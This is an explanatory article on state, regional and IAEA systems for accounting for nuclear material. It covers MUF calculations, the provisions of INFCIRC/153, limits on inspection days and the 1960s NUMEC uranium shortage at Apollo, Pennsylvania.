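# State and regional systems of nuclear material accounting and control

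## How nuclear material is counted and who checks the count

A state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC) is the set of laws, records, measurements and reports, together with the responsible authority, by which a country keeps track of its uranium, plutonium and thorium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to renounce them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, verify that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. This verification is called safeguards. Each country keeps the primary accounts, and IAEA inspectors check them. In the European Union, and in Brazil and Argentina, a regional authority operates between the national authorities and the IAEA and runs its own inspections. The same kilogram of plutonium can therefore appear in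 three or four sets of accounts, and much of the argument about these systems concerns how far the higher authorities may rely on figures from those below them.

### Why uranium and plutonium have ledgers

Inspectors look mainly for diversion, the removal of declared nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which one cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235, the readily fissile isotope), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium of lower enrichment. These quantities are small compared with the tonnes of such materials that large civil plants handle.

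How soon a loss is detected also matters. The IAEA estimates that a state with its workshops ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, and pure plutonium oxide in one to three weeks. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. An annual stocktaking may therefore reveal a loss of plutonium metal long after the metal has become part of a weapon.

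A nuclear plant needs bookkeeping to show how much material it holds, since fences and guards only keep people away from it. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares this bookkeeping to financial accounting and stock control, but warns of "vast differences". As in a business, the plant keeps a general ledger, enters every receipt and shipment, and periodically takes stock and compares the result with the books. But it has to weigh powder and sample liquid rather than count banknotes, so every figure has some error. The ledger also has standard entries for changes in the material itself, because reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, and half of any quantity of one plutonium isotope decays in a little over fourteen years.

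### One balance, worked through

The basic unit of these accounts is the material balance area. This is a defined area, often a plant or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and can establish, when necessary, everything present. Establishing what is present means taking a physical inventory: the operator lists and measures all the batches on hand. The period between two such stocktakings is the balance period. At its end the operator compares the stock found with the stock that the books predict, and the difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

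MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in parentheses is the book inventory. Take a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium powder:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening physical inventory (PB) | 500 |
| Receipts (X) | + 1,200 |
| Shipments (Y) | − 1,190 |
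| Book inventory | 510 |
| Closing physical inventory (PE) | − 504 |
| Material unaccounted for (MUF) | 6 |

A MUF of 6 kg is three-quarters of a significant quantity, but whether it is cause for concern depends on how well the plant measures its material. The measurement errors in the four terms combine to give the MUF a standard error, written σ(MUF). If σ(MUF) is 3 kg, the 6 kg lies two standard errors from zero. Even if nobody took anything, a plant whose errors are normally distributed around zero would show a MUF of 6 kg or more about once in every 44 balances. An inspector has good reason to ask questions about such a result, but an inspectorate that closes several dozen such balances a year should expect to question plants where nothing was taken now and then.

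Innocent causes of material unaccounted for (MUF) include a scale that reads slightly high, a batch that a clerk enters twice, and plutonium that settles in pipes, filters and process vessels, known as hold-up. Operators recover some hold-up when they clean the equipment and some only when they dismantle the plant. Until then, they mostly estimate it from models. MUF can also be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

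A MUF of 6 kg therefore neither proves theft nor rules out a large one. With a standard error of 3 kg, the result fits any true loss from almost nothing to about 12 kg (the 95 per cent confidence interval), and the upper part of that range exceeds a significant quantity. Even a MUF of zero would not rule out theft. If a thief took 3 kg, measurement error would bring the MUF down to zero or below about one time in six. If the inspectorate investigated every MUF above 4.9 kg, it would raise a false alarm in one out of twenty balances with no loss. It would detect a loss of 8 kg about 85 per cent of the time, but a loss of 3 kg only about a quarter of the time. A patient thief would therefore take small amounts repeatedly. One way to detect this is to add up the MUF over several periods. Each closing stock is also the next opening stock, so the intermediate stocktakings cancel out. Steady losses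 then accumulate, though so do some of the measurement errors.

A standard error of 3 kg assumes more accurate measurement than the IAEA expects. It is 0.25 per cent of the plutonium received, while the IAEA's expected values, based on operating experience in the 1970s, are 0.5 per cent for plants that fabricate plutonium fuel and 1 per cent for plants that reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium. For 1,200 kg, these give standard errors of 6 kg and 12 kg. At 12 kg, the MUF in the example would be unremarkable, and a missing significant quantity (8 kg) would be smaller than the standard error. A larger reprocessing plant that separated 8,000 kg a year would have, at 1 per cent, a standard error of 80 kg on its annual balance, or ten significant quantities. That balance alone could not rule out a loss of 8 kg. This is one reason why inspectors also use seals and cameras, and why large plants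 may draw up balances much more often than once a year.

### Counting items and measuring bulk

These problems with errors arise with bulk material, meaning powders, liquids and gases, or pellets too numerous to identify one by one. Plants that convert, enrich, fabricate or reprocess nuclear material handle it in bulk, and a nonzero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal at these plants.

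Most reactors and fuel stores, by contrast, hold their material in items such as sealed fuel assemblies, each with its own identity, and nobody opens them on site. Inspectors count the items, check their identities and test whether they are still intact. MUF at such a place should be exactly zero. If the books list 200 assemblies and the store holds 199, somebody has made a mistake or removed an assembly, and measurement error cannot explain the difference. To hide a removal from the count, someone would have to leave a dummy in place of the real assembly, so inspectors also take radiation readings.

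A fuel factory that has both kinds of material can place its finished assemblies in one balance area and its powder in another, which confines the measurement error to the powder. The distinction is even more important for a whole country. Accounting is fairly simple for a state that has only power reactors and buys its fuel abroad. The quality of the national system matters most in states that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, where accounting is hard.

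### Two adversaries

National authorities and the IAEA use much the same accounting records, but for different purposes. A domestic system protects the state against theft, including theft by plant employees, and against operators who measure badly or keep careless books. The government wants the true figure and can punish anyone who conceals it. International safeguards protect other states against cheating by the government itself, which runs the domestic system, appoints its officials and may own the plant.

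Suppose that 6 kg really is missing from the example plant and somebody covers it up by recording shipments of 1,196 kg instead of 1,190. The MUF falls to zero. If an employee did this, the fraud will probably fail when the receiving plant weighs the delivery and finds 6 kg less than recorded, a gap that accountants call a shipper/receiver difference. A government, however, can have the receiving plant record 1,196 kg as well. It can also borrow material from another facility during an inspection, or keep inspectors out of a building on some pretext. The IAEA lists all of these among the concealment methods it has to consider.

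International safeguards and domestic security still overlap considerably. The IAEA wrote its accounting handbook for states that want both to satisfy its inspectors and to secure their material at home, and its *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) lists a lower risk of unauthorised use among the benefits of cooperation. Better scales and records serve both purposes. But while a minister who suspects an operator can send the national inspectorate and believe its report, the IAEA cannot take that inspectorate's findings on faith, because it would be accepting the word of the state it is checking. It can use the inspectorate's work, but it must reach its own conclusion about diversion, based on evidence it has obtained or authenticated itself. This does not mean that the IAEA presumes guilt. When its analysts map the routes by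 which a state could technically acquire weapons material, they do not judge whether the state intends to use them.

### From the operator to Vienna

The plant operator divides the plant into balance areas, measures what comes in and goes out, takes the physical inventory and closes the balance. The national safeguards authority, typically a nuclear regulator or a government department, makes sure operators follow the rules, verifies their accounts as national law provides, sends reports to the IAEA and arranges access for IAEA inspectors. Where several states have set up a regional authority, it takes over some or all of these tasks in each of them. The two main examples are Euratom in the European Union and the Brazilian–Argentine agency ABACC.

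The IAEA checks the count last. It compares the plant's records with the state's reports, makes its own measurements, judges how effective the state or regional system is and informs the state of its findings. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

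According to the IAEA's description of these duties, the operator, the state or regional authority, and the IAEA each test the material unaccounted for (MUF) against its standard error. Repeating the test is a sensible precaution if one of these organizations may be lying, but an unnecessary expense if all of them are honest.

### Agreements, and what the IAEA can conclude

The IAEA's inspection rights in a state depend on the agreements that state has signed. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state places all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities under verification. These agreements follow a model, INFCIRC/153, that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1971. According to the IAEA, 182 states had such an agreement in force in 2024. Many of them own very little nuclear material, and a small quantities protocol suspends most of the detailed procedures for them, but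 they must still run a working system of accounts.

The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no duty to accept safeguards. Each has made a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists civil facilities and the IAEA chooses where on the list to apply safeguards. They did this partly to calm fears that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The IAEA chooses few facilities. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's table of IAEA findings for 2024 lists ten across the five states. Three states outside the treaty have an older type of agreement that covers only specified items.

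Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state could balance its declared accounts to the gram and still run a secret plant elsewhere, which better measurement of the declared material would not reveal. After undeclared nuclear material and activities were found in some states with such agreements in the early 1990s, the IAEA set out to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. A state that adopts it reports on a much wider range of activities, from uranium mines to nuclear research and exports of specialised equipment, and gives inspectors access to more places. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 states had a protocol in force in June 2025 and 47 had a safeguards agreement but no protocol.

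Only a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol can receive the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To draw it, the IAEA must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material or misused declared plants, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Other states under comprehensive agreements can receive at most the narrower finding that their *declared* material remained in peaceful use. Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion, it can reduce its inspections at certain facilities. The conclusion is still a judgement based on the absence of warning signs, and the IAEA claims to give credible but not absolute assurance.

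The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reported that 75 states had the broader conclusion for 2025, while the evaluation of 63 others with both instruments was still going on. Ukraine did not receive it, because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared. The IAEA could not draw any conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. In a letter of 29 January, the IAEA (2026) had told Iran that without Iranian declarations, reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that nobody had diverted the declared material. Iran answered four days later that military attacks and continuing threats had made the normal application of safeguards legally untenable.

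## What the law asks of a national system and of the IAEA

INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA reprinted in 1972 as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, is a template from which each state negotiates its own binding agreement. Almost every paragraph begins "The Agreement should provide". Subsidiary Arrangements turn the agreement's rules into procedures. They include an attachment for each plant that fixes the measuring points, the reporting codes and the timing of the physical inventory. Paragraphs 7, 31 and 32 of the template set out the basic division of labour between the state and the IAEA.

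### Paragraphs 7, 31 and 32

Under paragraph 7, the state must establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of all nuclear material under safeguards. To ascertain that nobody has diverted material, the IAEA verifies the "findings of the State's system", so it starts from figures the state has already produced. The IAEA must also make "independent measurements and observations", so that verification is more than a review of paperwork, and it must take due account of the technical effectiveness of the state's system.

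In its 2016 guidance for states, the IAEA interprets paragraph 7 as requiring the agency to reach its conclusions independently. The paragraph mentions only measurements and observations, and the IAEA states that the guidance has no legal status. Still, this interpretation is hard to avoid, because paragraph 2 gives the IAEA itself the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all the material.

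Paragraph 31, by contrast, requires the IAEA to "make full use" of the state's system and avoid "unnecessary duplication" of the state's work. A government can cite this to object to inspectors reweighing a container it has already weighed, and the inspectors can cite paragraph 7 in response. The wording somewhat favours the inspectors, because paragraph 31 applies "pursuant to paragraph 7" and while the IAEA is carrying out its verification. Using the state's system is therefore part of verification and cannot replace it. But neither paragraph specifies how much duplication is necessary.

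Paragraph 32 requires the national system to be based on material balance areas and lists what it must contain. The state needs a system for measuring the nuclear material that a plant receives, produces, ships, loses or holds, and for estimating the precision and accuracy of those measurements. It needs procedures for evaluating shipper/receiver differences and unmeasured accumulations and losses, and for taking the physical inventory. It also needs records and reports for each balance area, checks that the accounts are kept properly, and procedures for reporting to the IAEA.

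This list does not require a state to have inspectors who measure material themselves. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the mid-1970s, distinguishes two levels of national checking. At level I, the authority satisfies itself that operators are *able* to account for their material, and in some countries it occasionally tests their performance. At level II, it continuously verifies that the accounting and control have in fact worked, which is close to what the IAEA has to establish for itself. Most national systems at the time stopped at level I. Both levels satisfy the model agreement, but they differ greatly in what they give the IAEA to make "full use" of.

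### One shipment through the books

Suppose that on 10 March a reprocessing plant ships a batch of plutonium oxide containing 20,000 g of plutonium to a fuel plant in the same country. The shipping plant's accounting records show the date, the batch, its composition and the receiving balance area. Its operating records contain the calibrations, sample analyses and error estimates that support the recorded weight. The state must ensure that plants keep both kinds of record for at least five years. The fuel plant records the receipt using the shipper's figure, before measuring anything.

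Both operators report to the national authority, which checks that the figures are correct, complete and in the agreed format. The authority must then send the IAEA an inventory change report for each balance area within 30 days of the end of the month, in this case by 30 April. The IAEA then has a decrease of 20,000 g at one plant and an increase of 20,000 g at the other, and the two entries should match.

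On 2 April the fuel plant finishes its measurements and finds 19,960 g. It keeps the original entry and records a shipper/receiver difference of 40 g, dated 2 April, which must be reported to the IAEA by 30 May. The IAEA's accounting handbook treats this entry as an adjustment that brings the reported figure into line with the receiver's books. Without it, the 40 g would be counted as material unaccounted for (MUF) at the end of the balance period. The adjustment separates a disagreement between two plants' measurements from a loss inside one plant. It also makes a small MUF less reassuring at a plant that regularly records large shipper/receiver differences. Inspectors may verify the explanations for both these differences and MUF.

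If the plant then moves the powder from its store to a press in the same balance area, it does not report the move. The IAEA next sees that powder in the accounts when it leaves the area, changes in some reportable way or appears in the physical inventory. The operator takes this inventory by listing every batch present at midnight on the chosen date. The authority sends the list to the IAEA as a physical inventory listing, together with a material balance report, which shows the opening stock, the period's increases, decreases and adjustments, the closing stock and the MUF. Both are due within 30 days of the stocktaking. *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001), the model instructions for these documents, allows a state to attach a concise note to any of the three reports, for example to explain a correction.

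A state must normally notify the IAEA at least two weeks before nuclear material is prepared for shipment abroad if the shipment contains more than one "effective kilogram", which for plutonium is one kilogram. Smaller shipments to the same country within three months are added together and count towards this threshold. A state that suspects a loss above an agreed limit must send a special report without delay.

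Inspectors may verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material by taking measurements, obtaining duplicates of the operator's samples, testing the calibration of instruments and using their own instruments. On routine inspections, they have access only to the records and to the "strategic points" named in the Subsidiary Arrangements. The IAEA's technical conclusion for each material balance area is a statement of the material unaccounted for (MUF) over a given period, with its limits of accuracy.

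### The ceiling on inspection days

The IAEA model limits how much routine inspection a state has to accept. The unit is the person-day, one inspector's access to a facility for up to eight hours in a day, and 300 of them make a person-year. Converted into days, the yearly limits in paragraphs 79 and 80 are as follows:

| Type of place | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Any place with no more than 5 effective kilograms | one inspection |
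| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is more |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. This unit weights uranium by its usefulness for weapons. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium at 90 per cent counts as 810 effective kilograms, and a tonne of reactor fuel at 4 per cent counts as 1.6.

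For a plutonium plant with 400 effective kilograms, the square root is 20 and the ceiling is 600 person-days, enough for two inspectors for 300 days. For a plant with 100 effective kilograms, the formula gives 300 person-days, but the minimum raises the ceiling to 450. The minimum applies only below 225 effective kilograms. If the fuel plant in the earlier worked balance ships its 1,190 kg of plutonium every year, its ceiling is about 1,035 person-days.

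The ceiling on inspection days rises only with the square root of the amount of material. The reprocessing plant in the earlier example, which separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, handles twenty times as much as a plant with 400 kg, but its ceiling of about 2,680 person-days is only about four and a half times as high. The largest plants therefore have the fewest permitted inspection days per kilogram, and they are also the plants where an inspector learns least from the annual balance.

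These are maximums, and paragraph 78 requires the IAEA to keep inspections to the minimum that still makes safeguards effective. The IAEA and the state can agree on other maximums if the Board of Governors finds the change reasonable. If the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate, it may seek special inspections, which can be in addition to the routine total.

### What a good national system can save

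Paragraph 81 lists the factors that determine how much inspection a plant actually gets within its ceiling. They include the form of the material, the layout of the country's nuclear industry, its trade in nuclear material with other states, and advances in safeguards techniques. The effectiveness of the national system matters most here. The IAEA must consider how fully the state has implemented the measures in paragraph 32, how promptly it reports, whether its reports agree with the IAEA's own verification, and the size and accuracy of the MUF, "as verified by the Agency".

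The IAEA must also consider how far the operators are "functionally independent" of the national system. If a plant's own managers run the national accounts, the operator is in effect checking itself. If a separate authority runs them, a dishonest operator has to deceive or recruit someone outside the plant. This separation is valuable against a thief or a careless company, but much less so against a government that can give orders to both the operator and the authority.

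The model assigns no weights to these factors, so if a plant has a ceiling of 600 person-days, there is no way to calculate whether an excellent national system should bring the actual figure down to 500 or to 200. The IAEA's article from the 1970s describes one way of reducing the IAEA's effort. Where a state continuously achieved level II in coordination with the IAEA, the Board had accepted that the IAEA could aim to detect only a larger missing quantity. The IAEA would also verify physical inventories less often than the national inspectors did. If the national system fell short, the IAEA could raise its effort again, up to the level it applied in states with only level I. But according to the article, nobody had quantified how stricter national criteria would make the IAEA's own statements timelier or better.

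### The case for relying on the state's data

The argument for relying on the state's data assumes that the data are good. Paragraph 32 requires the things that make them good, and the IAEA can test this assumption by comparing past reports with its own measurements. The argument also assumes that checking a sample is enough to show whether the data are still good. If both assumptions hold, re-measuring everything would waste money and disrupt plants without adding much assurance.

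Simple arithmetic partly supports the premise about samples. Suppose a store holds 400 kg of plutonium in 200 cans of 2 kg each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four cans and replace them with dummies. If inspectors choose cans at random and always recognise a dummy when they measure one, they need to measure 32 cans for an even chance of finding at least one dummy, and 105 for a 95 per cent chance. If the same plutonium is in 4,000 cans of 100 g, the thief has to replace 80 of them, and about 150 measurements give a 95 per cent chance. Sampling therefore lets inspectors skip most of the measurements when the items are small, but with the large cans they would still have to measure more than half. The thief could also take the 8 kg by removing 40 g from each of the 200 large cans. A quick radiation check might then miss the shortage, while a few precise measurements would probably reveal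 it.

The objection to relying on a national system's data is that the state supplying the data is the party under suspicion. Experts who met in Tokyo in 1973 to advise the IAEA on national systems concluded that such systems are directed against diversion by "operators, individuals or groups" within the state's jurisdiction, a list that does not include the government itself. Years of accurate reports show that a country's measurements are competent, but they are weaker evidence that its government will remain honest. A government with excellent accountants is also better able to falsify its accounts consistently.

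Suppose that, in the sampling example, national inspectors have already measured all 200 cans. If the worry is theft by an employee, their work may make further checks almost redundant. But if the government itself is diverting material and the inspectors obey it, the IAEA still has to check 105 cans for a 95 per cent chance of finding a dummy, the same number as if the state had measured none.

A good national system can save the IAEA effort, even when the government itself is the possible diverter. It gives inspectors the reliable list of items they need to draw a proper sample, and they lose less time to clerical errors and missing papers. Accurate measurement also makes it harder to hide diverted material in the "material unaccounted for" (MUF), a method of concealment that safeguards planners had to allow for, as Bytchkov and Carlson note in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards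 system and the formation of safeguards culture* (2024). This holds only if the IAEA has verified the measurement error for itself, because a state that overstated the error could hide more material. Better accounts cannot show that a state's declarations are complete, so the case for relying on the national system concerns only their correctness.

### Using data, sharing work and delegating the conclusion

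Much of the argument about reliance becomes clearer when one separates three things an inspectorate might do with another inspectorate's work. For example, a state might list a can as containing 2,000 g of plutonium.

The IAEA *uses the data* when its inspector takes the state's figure of 2,000 g from the list, selects the can and measures it to check the figure. Paragraph 31 requires at least this use of the data, and the IAEA could hardly work without it.

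The two inspectorates *share the work* when a national inspector measures the can and the IAEA uses the result. The IAEA may watch the measurement, check the instrument's calibration or repeat a random selection of the readings. The IAEA's 2016 guidance accepts this kind of arrangement, with verification based on a random sample of a national or regional inspectorate's findings. Euratom and the IAEA set the rules for sharing their work in a protocol to their safeguards agreement.

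The IAEA would *delegate the conclusion* if it accepted a national certificate that all 200 cans were in order and used it as the basis for reporting that nobody had diverted material. The model agreement does not allow this. The IAEA's article from the 1970s, which otherwise advocates cooperation, states that responsibility for timely detection lies with the IAEA alone and "cannot be transferred".

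In practice, sharing can gradually turn into delegation. IAEA inspectors who watch one measurement in five have evidence about the other four if they choose which one to watch at the last minute, but much less if the national inspectorate chooses for them. The discount for level II states in the 1970s raises the same difficulty. If the IAEA aims to detect only larger losses because national inspectors are looking for smaller ones, its assurance about the smaller losses depends on the state. Paragraph 7 seems to permit an adjustment for *technical* effectiveness, but a technically effective inspectorate may still answer to the government under suspicion.

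### Accounting and control

The model agreement contains little about control, the "C" in SSAC. Accounting establishes how much material there is and where it is, while control governs who may touch, move or use it, and under what conditions. Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs list typical control measures in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*. Under the two-person rule, nobody is ever in a position to remove material alone. Separation of duties assigns the steps of a process to different people. Other measures limit access to certain rooms, check people for nuclear material as they leave, and use seals to show whether anyone has opened a container.

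The eight items in paragraph 32 mention none of these. *The Meaning of "Control" in "SSAC"* (Robertson, Hirai and Vidaurre-Henry, 2017) reports that states considered specific control requirements when they negotiated INFCIRC/153 in the early 1970s, but rejected them, arguing that monitoring such "physical security" measures lay outside the IAEA's safeguards mandate. As a result, according to Larsen and colleagues, the IAEA treats control as the exclusive responsibility of the state. An IAEA inspector can therefore find that 40 g is missing, but has no general right to check whether the plant enforces its two-person rule. The IAEA's handbook accordingly uses "control" narrowly, to mean administrative control over the possession, use and transfer of material and over the accounting system.

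According to the handbook, the accounts can in principle reveal a loss from any cause, but only after it has happened. Control measures help cover the time between stocktakings.

Safeguards and domestic security also set different targets. Larsen and colleagues write that the IAEA looks for a significant quantity and measures timely detection in months, whereas a domestic system tries to detect the removal of grams much sooner. This difference affects even the balance areas both use. A security manager wants many small areas, each with a responsible person, to trace a loss quickly to one room. A few large areas may suit the IAEA better, because it does not have to recover the material and random sampling is more economical in a large inventory.

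Robertson and colleagues note that the IAEA has nevertheless recognised in its own guidance that national control measures are crucial to effective safeguards. Plant operators who cannot tell who moved a container will also struggle to explain a discrepancy in their accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, a strong domestic programme supplies most of what a state needs for its reports to the IAEA, but a system built only to satisfy the IAEA will typically fall short of the state's domestic security needs. They add that some states wrongly assume that material under international safeguards is therefore adequately protected against theft.

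## Domestic control against theft and the uranium missing from NUMEC

Domestic material control is a state's protection of nuclear material against loss and theft within its borders. It combines accounting with guards, locks, access rules and checks on movements. Larsen and colleagues note that United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every member state to account for and secure nuclear materials in production, use, storage and transport. This duty has applied since 2004, whether or not a state has a safeguards agreement.

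In 1965 the United States discovered that a private American fuel plant was missing enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs and could not explain the loss. No international inspector had counted the plant's stock. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist, and the US safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in 1980. The US government owned the uranium, supplied it to the company and made the rules for looking after it. The government has never established where the missing uranium went.

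### Paying for what went missing

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built the country's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated private nuclear plants until Congress split it up in the mid-1970s. It leased highly enriched uranium to companies that turned it into reactor fuel, and charged them for any they lost. *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* (Gilinsky, 2013) explains that the AEC assumed companies would keep their losses low because the material was valuable. Victor Gilinsky later sat on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work.

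The AEC required little else. Its former chairman Glenn Seaborg described the 1960 rules in a memoir, which Gilinsky and Roger Mattson, another former NRC official, quote in a 2010 article that the Institute for Research: Middle Eastern Policy (2011) attached to a request for NRC records. Under those rules, the AEC could learn how much material a company shipped abroad only from the company's own books, and nobody physically checked the shipments. Private plants did not have to guard the uranium, and not everyone who handled it needed a security clearance or even US citizenship.

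Financial liability works reasonably well against waste. A company that loses uranium through a leaking filter has a reason to repair it, at least if the repair costs less than the uranium. Liability works poorly against theft, because a thief may value the material at far more than the official price. In February 1966 the AEC valued 61 kg of highly enriched uranium missing from a single contract at $736,600, or about $12,000 a kilogram. At that price, a significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) cost roughly $300,000. A government that wanted a bomb and could not buy the uranium openly would have found this cheap, and a thief working for it could have paid the AEC's bill and kept the uranium.

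Payment for lost material can also make the loss look settled. NUMEC's president told the AEC in 1965 that the company had paid up to $1 million for material lost in earlier years. At the 1966 price, $1 million would cover more than 80 kg. AEC officials had complained about the company's performance, but they did not carry out a thorough inventory until late 1965. In February 1966, AEC staff told the commissioners that the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might miss a systematic diversion by a shipper working with a foreign government.

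### The shortage at Apollo

The company was the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), with a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had helped develop the reactor of the first nuclear submarine, founded it in 1957. In early 1965 the AEC's Oak Ridge office took a routine inventory of the leased uranium and found a significant shortage. That November the AEC sent accounting experts, who supervised an inventory of the whole plant and used independent laboratories to help trace the losses.

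Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified files with commentary, includes an April 1966 report that put the plant's cumulative shortage since the start of operations at 178 kg of uranium-235. Known kinds of processing loss accounted for about 84 kg, which left 93.8 kg, nearly four significant quantities, unexplained. NUMEC paid for the missing material but later disputed the calculation and attributed the rest to processing losses too.

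The 178 kg loss averages about 22 kg a year over eight years, just under one significant quantity annually. The losses were uneven, however, and the AEC's reconstruction showed the largest in 1963. Some of the uranium had been gone for years before the AEC had a figure it trusted.

The count continued under later owners. The oil company Atlantic Richfield bought NUMEC in 1967 but kept Shapiro as president until 1970. Babcock & Wilcox, a maker of reactors and fuel, took over in 1971, stopped processing highly enriched uranium in 1978 and then dismantled the plant. A Department of Energy (DOE) history of US highly enriched uranium, completed in 2001 and declassified in 2006, gives figures for the whole period.

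| Date | Cumulative shortage (kg of uranium-235) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 1965 | 178 | AEC survey; 93.8 kg of it unexplained |
| End of 1966 | about 260 | NUMEC's own records of uranium-235 losses |
| 1968 | 269 | DOE history |
| 1978 | 463 | Total before dismantling |
| 1982 | 337 | After subtracting 95 kg recovered and an estimated 31 kg in walls and floors |
| Whole life of the plant | 345 | DOE history: 269 kg up to 1968, 76 kg afterwards |

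The total shortage grew by 91 kg between 1965 and 1968, a remarkable amount for a plant that the AEC had just investigated. Some accounts mix total and unexplained shortages. The 2010 article, for instance, states that the unexplained losses of 1966 to 1968 were even larger than those discovered in 1965. That holds only if one subtracts the roughly 100 kg that remained unexplained in 1965 from the total shortage of 269 kg in 1968.

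### What the investigators asked

The FBI had jurisdiction over suspected crimes under the Atomic Energy Act. In February 1966 Seaborg told Congress that an FBI inquiry was not warranted without evidence or suspicion of a crime. AEC staff had meanwhile decided to tell the agency's congressional oversight committee that the AEC had no evidence or suspicion of diversion but could not say unequivocally that none had happened.

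An AEC team then asked about 36 NUMEC employees whether they knew of any diversion. According to the 2010 article, an AEC lawyer had instructed the team to take no written statements and to return to Washington at the first sign of illegal activity. None knew of a diversion, though some guards volunteered that one would have been possible. The FBI interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should have registered as a foreign agent, since NUMEC had a joint company with Israel's atomic energy commission. The agents did not ask him about the missing uranium. The statement that there was "no evidence" of theft therefore meant little in 1966, because nobody had seriously looked for any.

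The AEC's organisation contributed to the problem. Hollingsworth, its general manager, acknowledged to Congress in February 1966 that responsibilities within the agency overlapped, including those for accounting and physical security at some plants. The AEC also wanted the industry it was examining to grow. Gilinsky argues that the commissioners worried more about harm to their nuclear power programme than about the missing uranium.

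In April 1968 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, asked the attorney general for a discreet investigation of Shapiro's relations with Israel. The FBI tapped Shapiro's telephone and recorded frequent contacts with Israeli officials. It recommended that the AEC end his access to classified work. When the AEC declined to act, the FBI stopped its active investigation in September 1969. The FBI was first told to investigate the disappearance itself in 1976, more than ten years after the uranium went missing, when a CIA official had told the NRC that the agency believed the uranium was in Israel. Shapiro, who died in 2016, always denied any diversion, and the Justice Department never charged him.

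Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), could not resolve the case either. Its 1978 report, quoted in FAS's *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, says that all the investigations had ended with "no definitive answer". GAO's *Request for Information Relating to Report on Nuclear Diversion* (1979) calls the CIA and FBI files vital to a complete investigation but notes that GAO had no power to compel their release.

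### The case for process loss

Uranium went missing at most plants that handled it in bulk. The DOE history puts the total US shortage from 1945 to 1996 at 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, about half of it at commercial plants. Apollo had the largest commercial shortage, but Nuclear Fuel Services, another private company, came close with 325 kg. The government's Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge recorded a shortage of 1,017 kg, while the Savannah River site in South Carolina recorded an apparent gain of 422 kg. Theft cannot explain a gain, so measurement errors and poor records can evidently add up to hundreds of kilograms without any theft.

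These totals are not adjusted for how much uranium each plant processed. Hollingsworth told Congress in 1966 that NUMEC's cumulative losses exceeded those of companies with comparable operations. Gilinsky and Mattson calculate from surviving records that Apollo lost more than 2 per cent of its highly enriched uranium in the ten years up to 1968, and less than 0.2 per cent in the ten years after. They interpret the drop as a sign of theft under the original management.

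The contrast between the earlier and later loss rates is probably less sharp than it looks. If the total was 269 kg in 1968 and 463 kg in 1978, about 194 kg went missing in between. DOE's figure of 76 kg for the later period seems to subtract the uranium that Babcock & Wilcox recovered from the building, some of which may have settled there in NUMEC's time. Without that subtraction, the later loss rate is nearer 0.5 per cent. This is still only about a quarter of the earlier rate, but a change of management could have removed careless supervisors as easily as thieves. Babcock & Wilcox also brought the plant's accounting up to industry standards, which by itself would reduce the apparent losses.

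The most tangible evidence is the uranium recovered when the plant was dismantled. The journalist Seymour Hersh argued in a 1991 book that the missing 100 kg had turned up in the equipment and the concrete. Gilinsky rejects this because 337 kg remained missing after the dismantling, and because the AEC may already have counted some of the recovered uranium among the known losses of 1965. Both points are sound, and they refute the claim that the recovery cleared NUMEC. But the find is still relevant, contrary to Gilinsky's conclusion, because it shows that the plant could hold more than 100 kg of uranium in places where its books did not record it. That makes an innocent loss of 94 kg easier to believe.

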